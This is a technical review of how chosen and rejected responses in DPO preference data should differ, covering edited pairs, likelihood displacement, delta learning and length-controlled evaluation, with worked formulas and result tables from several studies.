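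Both datasets contained rewritten responses, so this experiment compares tighter edits with looser ones rather than edited pairs with independently written ones. It also supports the earlier evidence that the rejected response matters, since supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone reached 68.1 percent, far below DPO on the complete pairs.

GPT-4.1 both edited the responses and judged the results, which could have favoured the trained models. But a human expert gave similar ratings, 87.9 percent for DPO and 92.9 percent for TD-DPO. Both GPT-4.1 and the expert also rated TD-DPO about 9 points higher than DPO on the study's other two models, Yi-1.5-9B-Chat and Llama3-Chinese-8B-Chat.

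### Side effects of DPO on edited pairs

DPO damaged the model's language even with edited pairs. In the sycophancy tests, it raised the average reply length from 9.5 tokens to 17.8 and the rate of repeated four-token sequences from 1.0 to 4.1 percent. TD-DPO's replies averaged 7.8 tokens, with a repetition rate of 0.3 percent. Lai and colleagues found that DPO changed the probabilities of shared words more than TD-DPO did. DPO also made the model less likely to end its reply where the reference reply ended.

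The paper on TD-DPO concludes that the method works by leaving shared text alone, but its weights suggest a somewhat different explanation. A shared opening cancels exactly under DPO, whereas TD-DPO counts its words fully in the chosen response and only half in the rejected one, so half of the upward push on those words remains. TD-DPO therefore keeps training the model to write the shared text, much as supervised fine-tuning would, and this may be what protects the model's language.

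Training on the pairs with DPO may also have led the model to write longer replies. Chosen responses averaged 16.3 characters in the training data and rejected ones 12.8, presumably because a correction often adds a repeated question or a hint. Even a reviser that follows its instructions can introduce an unintended difference between chosen and rejected responses that usually runs in the same direction across pairs.

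### Repairing one fault at a time

A reviser can also limit the kind of change it makes. In *StageWell*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) built 1,849 pairs for Chinese conversations about everyday distress, such as pressure at school. A language-model judge checked replies for five qualities, including whether they acknowledged the user's feelings and gave practical advice. In each pair, the rejected response had a fault in one of these qualities, and the chosen response was a rewrite that repaired it. Their average lengths were almost equal, at 46 and 44 characters.

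The researchers trained Qwen3-14B, GLM-4-9B, Yi-1.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B by supervised fine-tuning on 12,445 conversations, then by DPO on the pairs. The table gives averages over the four models.

| Measure | Original models | After fine-tuning | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, from 1 to 5 | 2.67 | 3.82 | 3.99 |
| Replies that fit the expected stage of the conversation | 42% | 65% | 66% |
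| Conversations with a serious safety or boundary failure | 20% | 4.0% | 3.5% |

Fine-tuning produced most of the improvement, and DPO added 0.17 points of quality. DPO's smaller contribution may partly be due to its short training, which was only one pass over a small dataset. Wang and colleagues describe DPO's role as local refinement. They compare the original, fine-tuned and DPO models but do not include DPO on unedited pairs, so their results cannot show whether pairs made by repairing single faults work better than ordinary preference data.

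The scores for each quality partly test whether the model learned the particular repairs. Acknowledging feelings, the target of 408 pairs, gained 0.09 points, while giving practical advice, the target of 273, gained 0.19. Both scored about 4.1 after fine-tuning. So more repairs of a fault did not reliably bring more improvement in that quality. The same scoring system selected the faults and evaluated the trained models, so some of the gain may reflect that system's preferences.

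### Larger models

The largest models in these experiments had 14 billion parameters. Jiang and colleagues found that the full BMC method raised Qwen2.5-14B's length-controlled win rate 8.8 points above that of ordinary DPO, compared with 6.4 points for Llama 3 8B and 5.7 for Mistral 7B. Wang and colleagues found that Qwen3-14B also gained the most quality from DPO, 0.26 points compared with 0.13 to 0.15 for the smaller models. These results suggest that the benefit persists as models grow, at least up to this size. But both of the larger models are Qwen models, so the family may matter as much as the size.

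It is harder to test how far the results depend on the reviser being stronger than the model being trained. GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4.1 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct were all far more capable than the models they helped to train. A developer training one of the strongest available models has no such reviser and would have to rely on a model of similar ability, people, or checked reference answers.

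## The case for pairs that differ clearly

Other researchers recommend preference pairs whose responses differ clearly. They argue that training on similar responses can lower the probability of the chosen one, that a model can learn from a wide quality gap even when both responses are weak, and that the quality of the chosen response limits what a model can learn from a pair. The studies behind these arguments did not test edited pairs, whose responses can share most of their wording and still differ in quality.

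### How both probabilities can fall

DPO can widen the margin between the chosen and rejected responses while making both less probable. The lost probability then has to go to other responses. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this "likelihood displacement" and describes it as benign if those other responses are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

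The researchers looked for displacement in the simplest setting, a single prompt with one-word responses. The prompt contains a statement, and the model says whether it agrees. They fine-tuned each model on the chosen words, then ran DPO on one randomly picked prompt. The table gives the largest fall during training, averaged over ten runs.

| Model | Chosen and rejected word | Probability of the chosen word | Gaining words with a different meaning |
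|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.96 to 0.27 | None notable |
| OLMo 1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 to 0.01 | "Yes" |
| Gemma 2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 to 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama 3 8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 to 0.03 | None notable |
| Llama 3 8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 to 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

The probability went to other spellings of the chosen word, which is harmless, when the two words were opposites, but it often went to words with the opposite meaning when the two were close in meaning. Earlier researchers had attributed displacement to conflicting examples or long responses, but this experiment had neither.

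This happens because the network computes each word's logit as the inner product of that word's vector with a hidden state that all words share. As the egg example showed, DPO pushes directly on only two logits at the first difference between two responses. But training changes those logits partly by moving the hidden state in the direction of the chosen word's vector minus the rejected word's. This also raises the logit of any other word whose vector points that way.

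In this invented example, the first number in each vector stands for how negative the word is, and the second for how common it is as a reply.

| Word | Vector | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | (2, 1) | −1 | 0.85 | 0.13 |
| Never (rejected) | (3, 0) | −3 | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| Yes | (−2, 1) | +3 | 0.10 | 0.86 |

Subtracting the vector for "Never" from the vector for "No" gives (−1, 1), which points towards less negative and more usual replies. "Yes" fits that description better than "No" does. The ratio of the probability of "No" to that of "Never" rises from 17 to about 126, so the loss falls, but the model now outputs "Yes". This example keeps the word vectors fixed. Razin and colleagues find that displacement still grows with the similarity of the two words' vectors when the vectors also change.

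Closely edited pairs could have the same problem. In the egg pair, the direction from "two" to "ten" may also point toward "twenty", and training could raise the probability of "twenty" the most.

### The CHES score

In longer responses, displacement also depends on the hidden states before each token. Razin and colleagues summarize this with the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the hidden states from which the model predicts the tokens of the chosen response, and $H_l$ the same sum for the rejected one. The score is

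$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

It measures how much the rejected response overlaps with the chosen one inside the model, minus the chosen response's overlap with itself. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's probability. Suppose that $H_w$ is (3, 1):

| Rejected response | $H_l$ | CHES score |
|---|---|---|
| Near copy | (3, 0) | 9 − 10 = −1 |
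| Different response of similar length | (1, 3) | 6 − 10 = −4 |
| Much longer response | (6, 1) | 19 − 10 = 9 |

The long response scores highest because hidden states in current models nearly always have positive inner products, so each extra token adds to the overlap. To remove this effect, Razin and colleagues also define a length-normalized score, which uses the average hidden states in place of the sums:

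$$\overline{\mathrm{CHES}} = \langle \bar h_w, \bar h_l\rangle - \lVert \bar h_w\rVert^2$$

They tested the original score on UltraFeedback by training models on sets of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking, from the lowest scores to the highest. The higher the scores in a set, the more probability the chosen responses lost, though they gained probability in the lowest-scoring set. Ranking pairs by edit distance instead predicted almost nothing about these changes, and the chosen responses became more probable in nearly all of those sets.

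Shared wording is therefore a poor guide to displacement in ordinary preference data. This finding may not hold for closely edited pairs, because UltraFeedback contains few near copies. The normalized score suggests more reason for concern about them. Two identical responses score exactly 0, and no pair can score higher if its two average hidden states have the same length as vectors, so closely edited pairs would rank near the top. But identical responses also produce no update. For near copies, a high score may therefore mean that the chosen response's probability barely moves, and the tests on ordinary pairs can't establish whether this happens or displacement does.

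### When training for refusals reduced them

To see whether displacement can do practical harm, Razin and colleagues trained two chat models to refuse unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a collection of such requests. Refusals counted as better than compliant answers, and a reward model picked the winner when both responses refused or both complied. The models already refused most requests, so both responses were refusals for more than 70 percent of the prompts.

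After DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4 to 33.4 percent, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5 to 54.8 percent. Refusal rates fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. Probability had moved from the chosen refusals to harmful answers, much as it had moved from "No" to "Yes". The usual trade-off between safety and helpfulness does not explain the drop, because nothing in the training data rewarded helpfulness.

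Razin and colleagues then trained on only the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest normalized CHES scores, and refusal rates rose. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss also prevented the drop, but raised refusals less. Keeping up to 15 percent of the pairs worked about as well as keeping 5 percent, but keeping more brought back the drop. High-scoring pairs tended to contain two refusals or two compliant answers, and training on either type alone reduced refusals.

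This experiment is strong evidence against using pairs whose responses do the same thing about equally well, such as a refusal and a polished version of it. Correcting a dangerous dose in medical advice produces a pair that differs greatly in quality, although the two texts may be nearly identical. The experiment does not show whether such a difference makes a pair safe to use when its hidden states are still very similar.

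Later evidence shows that displacement can also accompany harm in general training. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, an 8-billion-parameter model got worse when it was trained to prefer responses from Qwen 2.5 72B over those from the 32B or 14B model, and both the preferred and rejected responses lost probability. The researchers suspect, but did not test, that the harm comes from lowering the probability of rejected responses that are much better than the trained model's own.

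A falling probability does not by itself indicate harm. In the CLAIR experiments described earlier, longer DPO training lowered the probability of both responses on all four datasets, but the model trained on edited pairs gained about 5 points on one version of the test. Razin and colleagues also say displacement may often be benign in general instruction-following, where DPO has a good record.

### Learning from the difference between weak responses

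Delta learning is the idea that a model can learn from the quality gap between two responses even if the chosen one is no better than what the model already writes, so that imitating it would not help. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* demonstrates this with the number of bold section headings in a response, which is easy to count. Llama 3.2 3B used an average of 5.9 headings per response before the experiment.

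| Training | Headings per response |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings preferred over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, both responses with 3 headings | 6.1 |

Training the model to imitate responses with three headings reduced the number it wrote, because it usually wrote more. Training it to prefer three headings over two raised the number far beyond either example, until nearly every word was a heading. The model had learned the direction of the difference without any limit on how far to go. This helps if the responses differ in quality, but training could also exaggerate any incidental difference that runs the same way in every pair.

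The same paper proves a version of the idea for logistic regression, where a model is a vector and its skill is the cosine of its angle with the correct vector. Two teachers label the data, one with skill $\alpha_c$ and a weaker one with skill $\alpha_r$, and a student with skill $\alpha_0$ learns to prefer the better teacher's labels. Training moves the student roughly along the difference between the teachers' vectors. The student improves, with high probability, if

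$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0\, s$$

where $s$ is the overlap between the student's errors and the difference in the teachers' errors. With teachers at 0.3 and 0.1 and a student at 0.6, the left side is 0.128, so the student can improve if $s$ is below about 0.21, even though it is already better than both teachers. The proof also requires enough dimensions and suitably limited training. Errors that both teachers share cancel in the difference, and with many dimensions the remaining errors rarely line up with the student's.

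For a realistic test, the researchers rebuilt the preference data for Tülu 3, an openly documented 8-billion-parameter model. The original data used strong models' responses to 271,000 prompts, which GPT-4o scored at a cost of about $10,000. The replacement used the same prompts but no judge. Every chosen response came from Qwen 2.5 3B and every rejected one from Qwen 2.5 1.5B. GPT-4o rated the new chosen responses 3.98 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.44 for the originals. Training on the new data still raised the model's score over eleven benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, slightly higher than training on the original data did.

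Qwen 2.5 3B, which wrote the chosen responses, averages 57.5 on the same benchmarks, about the same as the trained model. But it scores 63.1 on the mathematics benchmark MATH, where the trained model started at 31.2, so some of the gain may be ordinary learning from a better model. The still smaller Qwen 2.5 1.5B is a cleaner case because it solves only 66.2 percent of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, where the trained model started at 76.0. Training the model to prefer the 1.5B model's responses over those of a 0.5-billion-parameter model raised its GSM8K score to 79.8.

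To find out how large the gap should be, the researchers built datasets from all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models. Results improved as the average gap in GPT-4o's ratings grew to about 0.55 points on the five-point scale, then levelled off. The pairings of the 72B model with the 32B and 14B models were exceptions, and the size of the gap does not fully explain the damage they did.

Delta learning requires a gap in quality between the two responses, however much text they share. Correcting one wrong step in a proof could easily change its rating by more than half a point. Edits that change wording but not quality don't create this gap, and an instruction to make minimal changes may encourage them. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* suggests creating useful pairs through light human edits or by deliberately damaging existing responses.

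### Olmo 3's preference data

*Olmo 3* used delta learning for both a reasoning model, which writes out long chains of thought, and an instruct model, which answers directly. For the reasoning model, it used the Qwen pairs described earlier, made for 200,000 prompts. The larger Qwen model averages 48.1 points more than the smaller one on a set of ten benchmarks (83.2 versus 35.1).

Their 7-billion-parameter model started at 70.3 on those benchmarks. Fine-tuning it further on the chosen responses alone lowered the score to 64.5, while DPO on the complete pairs raised it to 72.9. The chosen responses came from a much stronger model, so they were not weak in the ordinary sense. The developers suggest that imitation failed because the model had already learned from better examples. The benefit of DPO lasted through reinforcement learning, after which the model scored 74.1 if it had gone through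 DPO first and 71.9 if it had not, although each figure comes from a single run.

For the instruct model, the developers first tried to update the UltraFeedback method by using a newer GPT judge and better models to write the responses. The table gives averages over nine benchmarks.

| Preference data | Average |
|---|---|
| None (fine-tuned model) | 51.9 |
| Data from the previous generation, OLMo 2 | 55.5 |
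| Newer judge and better response models | 55.4 |
| Weak models added to the pool | 56.3 |
| Lowest-scored response always rejected | 57.4 |
| Qwen pairs only | 57.6 |
| Qwen pairs and judged pairs together | 60.4 |

Better models did not improve on the old data, which the developers attribute to the chosen and rejected responses both being good. Making the rejected responses worse then added 2 points in two steps. This is the most direct support in *Olmo 3* for a wide gap in quality between the two responses, since the changes targeted the rejected ones. The advantage of combining both kinds of pair is less general than the average suggests. More than two thirds of the gain over Qwen pairs alone came from one reasoning benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, where the score rose from 49.5 to 66.9.

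Pairs with wide gaps also differed in length, which the developers did not want the model to learn from. In about a fifth of the unfiltered pairs, the chosen response was more than 500 tokens longer, whether the label came from a judge or from model size. The developers removed chat pairs whose lengths differed by more than 100 tokens. This made the model's answers shorter and lowered its scores on some mathematics benchmarks after DPO, but the 7-billion-parameter model did better after reinforcement learning. For conversations with several turns, they let the two versions differ only in the last turn, so that the label could not reflect differences in earlier turns.

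### The chosen response as the limit

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, argue that a wide gap helps mainly because it tends to come with a better chosen response. Suppose that, for each prompt, chosen responses come from a distribution $\pi_w$ and rejected ones independently from a distribution $\pi_l$. They show that the model with the lowest DPO loss is then

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

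A response gains probability if it is more common among chosen responses than among rejected ones. If $\beta$ is 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model, the formula reduces to $\pi_w$, and the trained model reproduces the chosen responses. Changing which bad responses are rejected has little effect, because the ratio is close to zero wherever chosen responses are rare. For example, replacing rambling answers with rude ones hardly changes the best model if neither kind is ever chosen.

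However, the formula does not impose a ceiling at the usual values of $\beta$. Suppose a useful feature appears in 60 percent of chosen responses, 40 percent of rejected ones and half of the reference model's. With $\beta$ at 1, the trained model would use it about 69 percent of the time. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the exponent is 10 and the rate exceeds 99.9 percent. This is the same overshoot as in the experiment with bold headings, and it means a model can in principle use a useful feature much more often than its chosen responses do.

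The assumption of independence matters more for edited pairs. In an edited pair, one response largely determines the other, and the separate distributions $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ leave out this relationship. If we shuffled the chosen responses among all the pairs for a prompt, the distributions and the formula's prediction would stay the same, even though the responses in each pair would no longer closely match. The formula therefore provides no evidence for or against using correlated pairs.

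Pan and colleagues also consider keeping the chosen responses fixed while the current model keeps writing new rejected ones. They show that, for small $\beta$, DPO comes close to supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses with a penalty for moving away from the reference model. DPO starts by giving every pair a weight of about one half, and the gradient of a model's log-probability averages to zero over its own samples, so the rejected responses have no effect on average. On UltraFeedback prompts, the two kinds of training reached length-adjusted win rates of 37.6 and 35.8 percent on AlpacaEval 2.

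The result only partly holds for CLAIR, whose rejected responses came from the model before training. Fine-tuning on CLAIR's revisions alone matched DPO on the complete pairs in one version of the paper's main test, but did much worse in the other.

Pan and colleagues tested how much the quality of the chosen response matters by training Tülu-3-8B-SFT, also the starting model in the delta learning experiments. They used a reward model to rank five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, then varied the chosen or the rejected response, one at a time. The figures are averages of three runs.

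| Chosen | Rejected | AlpacaEval 2 | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 36.5 | 64.8 | 77.4 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 | 63.4 | 76.9 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 | 63.3 | 76.7 |
| Best | High | 33.6 | 62.5 | 76.0 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 | 63.7 | 77.0 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 | 62.1 | 75.8 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 | 61.4 | 76.5 |

On AlpacaEval 2, lowering the quality of the chosen response reduced the score by up to 10.7 points, while raising the quality of the rejected response reduced it by up to 2.9. In Pan and colleagues' UltraFeedback results, scores on all three of these benchmarks fell each time the rejected response got better, although they conclude that its quality has no consistent effect. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, the quality of the rejected response mattered at least as much as that of the chosen one.

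Lowering the chosen response's quality also narrows the gap, so a further comparison tested the two effects separately. Improving the chosen responses while keeping the gap roughly constant added 7.1 to 8.7 points on AlpacaEval 2. Widening the gap while keeping the chosen responses identical added only 0.8 to 1.4 points. This is good evidence that the quality of the chosen response matters more than the gap for that benchmark, at least when a reward model defines quality.

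The source of the rejected response can matter more than its quality. When Pan and colleagues mixed in 10 percent of pairs whose rejected responses came from the trained model itself, the AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 34.5 to 39.4, though the average quality of the chosen responses stayed the same. When the chosen responses were poor, the same change added only 1.9 points. This result fits the design of CLAIR, which always uses the trained model's own answer as the rejected response.

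For developers who create pairs by editing responses, the argument from chosen quality is mainly a reason to use a capable reviser. BMC replaces the original chosen response with an improved version of the rejected one, and if the reviser is weak, that version could be worse than the response it replaces. But chosen quality cannot explain all the effects of edited pairs. Jiang and colleagues kept the chosen responses the same and used degraded copies of them as the rejected responses, which improved question answering but not mathematics.

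## Whether the responses should be close or far apart

Supporters and critics of correlated pairs often measure different things. The case for correlated pairs is about how much text the two responses share. The warnings about likelihood displacement are about how similar the model's hidden states are for the two responses, which the CHES score summarizes. Delta learning is about the difference in quality between the responses.

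The table compares four possible rejected responses to the egg question. The chosen response is always "Boil it for ten minutes, then cool it in water." Wording distance is the number of words to change, add or remove to turn one response into the other, divided by the word count of the longer one. The entries for internal similarity are guesses, because the true values depend on the model.

| Rejected response | Wording distance | Internal similarity | Quality gap |
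|---|---|---|---|
| Boil it for two minutes, then cool it in water. | 10% | High | Large |
| Boil it for ten minutes, then chill it in water. | 10% | High | None |
| Leave it in boiling water for ten minutes, then chill it. | 64% | Fairly high | None |
| Sorry, I can't help with cooking questions. | 100% | Low | Large |

The first two responses are equally close to the chosen one in wording, but only the first contains a mistake to learn from. The third says the same thing as the chosen response in different words, much like the pairs of refusals that made models refuse less often. Pairing the chosen response with the first one satisfies both sides. The two sides' advice conflicts only if small edits tend to leave the gap small, or if similar wording does harm even when the gap is wide.

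### Grouping pairs by edit distance

Jiang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B separately on each of their six UltraFeedback groups of about 10,000 pairs. The table shows the results of ordinary DPO on the unedited pairs. The win rates are length-controlled and come from AlpacaEval 2.

| Average edit distance | Win rate | Average size of the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.57 | 7.68% | 3.31 |
| 0.70 | 9.49% | 4.85 |
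| 0.73 | 10.50% | 4.86 |
| 0.76 | 10.01% | 5.33 |
| 0.83 | 8.57% | 6.31 |
| 0.95 | 7.91% | 13.00 |

Training worked best in the middle groups. With 805 test prompts, the difference of 2.8 points between the best and worst groups is about two standard errors, so it is uncertain exactly which group is best. Training with BMC's token weights also worked best in the third group, with a win rate of 13.3 percent compared with 9.9 percent in the sixth. The weights made the gradients almost the same size in these two groups, so large gradients probably don't explain why training on very different responses worked less well.

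The groups may also differ in topic, length and quality gap. Two models will probably write more similar answers when asked for a capital city than when asked for a story. If the responses in the closest group were often about equally good, that alone could explain its low win rate.

Editing the pairs raised the win rate in all six groups. In the four groups with the closest responses, it rose to 10.8, 10.9, 12.5 and 14.3 percent. Editing made the responses more alike, but the win rate in these four groups still rose with distance. The third group had an average distance of 0.56 after editing, almost the same as the first group before editing, but its win rate was nearly 5 percentage points higher. Edit distance alone cannot explain that difference. The two groups also had different prompts, and GPT-4 had written the chosen responses in the edited group. The results are also weak evidence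 about near-identical responses, because even the closest edited group had an average distance of 0.45.

### Selecting close pairs from the same responses

Researchers can separate closeness from quality more cleanly by keeping the prompts and the available responses fixed and changing only which two form a pair. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, did this with five responses to each of 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts. They gave each possible pair the score

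$$\mathrm{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(r_\Delta)-0.5}{e_\Delta+p_\Delta+1}$$

Here $r_\Delta$ is the difference in reward according to a reward model, $e_\Delta$ is the number of token edits between the responses, and $p_\Delta$ is the absolute difference in their log-probabilities under the reference model. The score is highest for pairs that differ a lot in reward but little in wording or log-probability. A pair with a reward difference of 0.04, 500 edits and a log-probability difference of 99 scores about 0.01/600. A pair with a reward difference of 0.03, 250 edits and a log-probability difference of 49 scores about 0.0075/300, which is 50% higher despite the smaller reward difference.

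The table shows what happened when Llama 2 7B Chat trained on pairs of its own responses, selected in different ways.

| Pair selected for each prompt | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 12.6% | 8.9% |
| Largest reward difference | 22.4% | 16.7% |
| Highest DCRM score | 22.4% | 16.1% |
| Highest score, ignoring edit distance | 24.0% | 14.6% |
| Highest score, ignoring log-probabilities | 22.1% | 15.6% |
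| Closest responses, ignoring reward | 14.8% | 13.0% |

Selecting for closeness alone lost most of the improvement on AlpacaEval. Selecting for both closeness and quality was no better than selecting for quality alone, though it helped with Llama 3.2 1B. For that model, selecting pairs by DCRM score reduced the average number of edits between the two responses from 434 to 356 and the reward difference by 15 percent, but the win rate rose from 22.8 to 24.8 percent. Closer wording can apparently make up for a slightly smaller difference in quality.

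The measure favours short responses because they need fewer edits. Its log-probability term does not measure internal similarity, since two unrelated responses can be equally probable. Selection also leaves most of the incidental differences in place. Huang and Goyal had GPT-4o-mini name the three most prominent differences in each of 200 pairs. Even among the pairs selected for Llama 3.2, only 45 percent of these differences concerned a relevant quality in which the chosen response was better, compared with 43 percent before selection.

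Whether two responses share an opening seems to matter less than how much they differ in quality. Kim, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *A Systematic Examination of Preference Learning through the Lens of Instruction-Following*, found that training on pairs with the same opening brought small but consistent improvements and was more stable. Pairs with a large difference in quality generally worked better than pairs with a small one, and a mixture of the two often worked best.

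### Moderate gaps and good responses

*AIR* varied the quality gap instead of the wording. He et al. built datasets of equal size with different gaps on their scale from 0 to 9. Pairs with a gap of 2 or 3 did best, averaging 1.3 points higher across the benchmarks than pairs with a gap of 1 and 5.4 points higher than pairs with a gap of 4 or more. The researchers suggest that small gaps are noisy and large ones make the task too easy.

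Another explanation is that the large gaps came from worse prompts. He et al. found that prompts worked better when different models' responses to them got similar scores, with a variance of 1.5 or less among five responses. If two of the five scores are 4 points apart, the variance is at least 1.6, so pairs with large gaps had to come mainly from the kinds of prompt that worked less well.

The quality of the chosen response mattered more than the gap, as it did for Pan and colleagues. With the distribution of gaps held fixed, pairs whose chosen response scored at least 8 did 9.35 points better than those whose chosen response scored 6 or less. When the researchers added their recommendations one at a time, moderate gaps raised the average by 0.45 points, and higher-scoring chosen responses raised it by another 1.36.

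He and colleagues also varied where the responses came from. The best pairs combined one response from the model being trained with one from another model, and either could be the chosen one. Training on these pairs gave an average score of 29.4 on three benchmarks. The average fell to 23.4 when the model's own response was always chosen, and to 15.9 when it was always rejected, which is below the 16.9 that the model scored before training. He and colleagues suspect that the model learned to recognize the source of a response instead of its quality. In the CLAIR pairs, the model's own response is also always rejected, yet training on them improved the model, so similar wording in the two responses may protect against this shortcut.

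Filtering existing pairs by quality gap can also change other properties of the data. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026), raising the required gap from one point to five cut the number of pairs from 148,764 to 1,815. The average response also became shorter, and the share of chosen responses from a stronger teacher model rose from about 30 percent to between 35 and 38 percent. Comparing these datasets therefore cannot isolate the effect of the gap. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) offers more control by selecting responses at fixed points in the reward distribution, such as the mean and one or two standard deviations above or below it.

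### Differences that match the desired change

Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, argue that neither closeness nor distance is best in itself. In their account, the rejected responses should differ from the chosen ones in the same way that the reference model differs from the model the developer wants, which they call the target. They describe this change with the differential information distribution:

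$$q(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the target model, and $Z$ makes the values sum to one. A response has a high value if the target gives it much more probability than the reference model does. If the chosen responses come from the reference model, DPO reaches the target when the rejected responses follow the distribution

$$\pi_l(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\pi^*(y)}\right)^{\beta}$$

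Suppose a model answers correctly half the time and uses bullet points half the time. The developer wants it to be correct 80 percent of the time without changing its formatting.

| Answer | Reference model and chosen responses | Target | Rejected responses, $\beta = 1$ | Rejected responses, $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, prose | 25% | 40% | 10% | 23.3% |
| Correct, bullet points | 25% | 40% | 10% | 23.3% |
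| Wrong, prose | 25% | 10% | 40% | 26.7% |
| Wrong, bullet points | 25% | 10% | 40% | 26.7% |

The rejected responses should be wrong more often than the chosen ones but use bullet points equally often. At the common setting of $\beta = 0.1$, about 53 percent of the rejected responses and 50 percent of the chosen ones should be wrong. This small difference is enough because DPO amplifies it when $\beta$ is small.

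The same result follows from Pan and colleagues' formula when the reference model is the source of the chosen responses. Neither the result nor the formula specifies which chosen response should be paired with each rejected one. The result therefore supports balancing incidental differences across a dataset, but does not establish whether to remove them from each pair.

It also depends on three assumptions:

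- The chosen responses come from the reference model. This is roughly true if the developer first fine-tunes that model on them, but not in BMC or CLAIR, where a stronger reviser writes them.
- Moving from the rejected responses to the reference model favours the same features as moving from the reference model to the target, in the same proportions. If the rejected responses are also ruder, DPO will make the model more polite whether or not the developer wanted that.
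- The pairs cover every possible response. Real datasets contain only a few responses to each prompt, so the model has to generalize from them.

A developer also cannot calculate the ideal rejected responses in advance, because the formula requires the target model's probabilities.

Won and colleagues first tested the theory on artificial data built to satisfy its condition, with a fixed set of classes in place of text. DPO recovered the target, and did so better than four other objectives. This confirms the mathematics but doesn't show that real preference data meets the condition. They then trained Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback and another instruction dataset, with and without the reference model in the loss. Standard DPO, which includes the reference model, produced higher rewards, which they interpret as evidence that real preferences describe a change from the reference model rather than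 the target itself. But a reference model also limits how far training can move the model, which may be why it helped. They did not vary how the rejected responses were made, so the formula's implications for choosing pairs remain untested on real text.

Their other experiments suggest that the best kind of training depends on the task. Won and colleagues argue that general instruction-following requires a model to spread probability over many responses, so chosen responses can lose probability as a normal part of learning. A version of DPO that raised the probability of chosen responses did better than standard DPO on factual questions but generally worse on open-ended instructions. Narrow corrections may therefore suit factual tasks best, but the experiment did not test this directly because it changed the objective and not the pairs.

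### An experiment that would settle the dispute

To settle the dispute, researchers would need to vary wording overlap and quality gap independently, with the same prompts, reviser and training objective throughout. The reviser could write every answer in two wordings, each with a correct version, a slightly flawed one and a seriously flawed one. If the chosen response is again "Boil it for ten minutes, then cool it in water", the four datasets would contain these rejected responses:

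| | Small quality gap | Large quality gap |
|---|---|---|
| Close wording | Boil it for eight minutes, then cool it in water. | Boil it for two minutes, then cool it in water. |
| Distant wording | Leave it in boiling water for eight minutes, then chill it. | Leave it in boiling water for two minutes, then chill it. |

For a random half of the prompts, the chosen response would use the second wording instead. All four datasets would then have the same chosen responses, and neither wording would predict the label. Researchers would have to check, using human judgments or known answers, that rewording had not changed the quality.

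If similar wording helps in itself, the close pairs should produce a better model at both sizes of gap. If only the quality gap matters, the two columns should differ but the two rows should not. Won and colleagues' formula also implies no difference between the rows once there is enough data, because each row has the same mix of chosen and rejected responses. The researchers should repeat the experiment with datasets of several sizes, because an advantage for close pairs that shrank as the dataset grew would mean that they reduce the amount of data needed without changing what the model eventually learns. They should also record each pair's CHES score and the probability of its chosen response during training, to find out whether close wording causes displacement even when the quality gap is large.

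## Whether correlated pairs remove the annotator's bias

A language model usually decides what to change in an edited pair, so its biases can remain in the pair. Jiang and colleagues are more optimistic about length bias. They found that models trained on BMC's edited pairs wrote shorter responses, and they conclude that such pairs direct training towards desired behaviour "rather than verbosity". Their main evidence is the length-controlled win rate.

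### How the length-controlled win rate works

In AlpacaEval 2, a GPT-4 model compares a model's responses to 805 prompts with reference responses from GPT-4 Turbo. The raw win rate is the share of comparisons the model wins. Because the judge tends to favour long responses, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) estimates what the win rate would be if the model's responses were as long as the reference ones. In simplified form, it fits a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

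$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma(q + c\,d)$$

Here $d$ is how much longer the response is than the reference, on a standardized scale, $c$ is how strongly length affects the judge, and $q$ is the model's advantage apart from length. The full version also accounts for the difficulty of each prompt. Setting $d$ to zero and averaging over the prompts gives the length-controlled win rate.

If $q$ is −0.4 and $c$ is 0.6, responses with a $d$ of 1 win 55 percent of the time and those with a $d$ of −1 win 27 percent, but the length-controlled rate is 40 percent in both cases. The adjustment therefore lowers the score of a model that writes more than the reference and raises the score of one that writes less.

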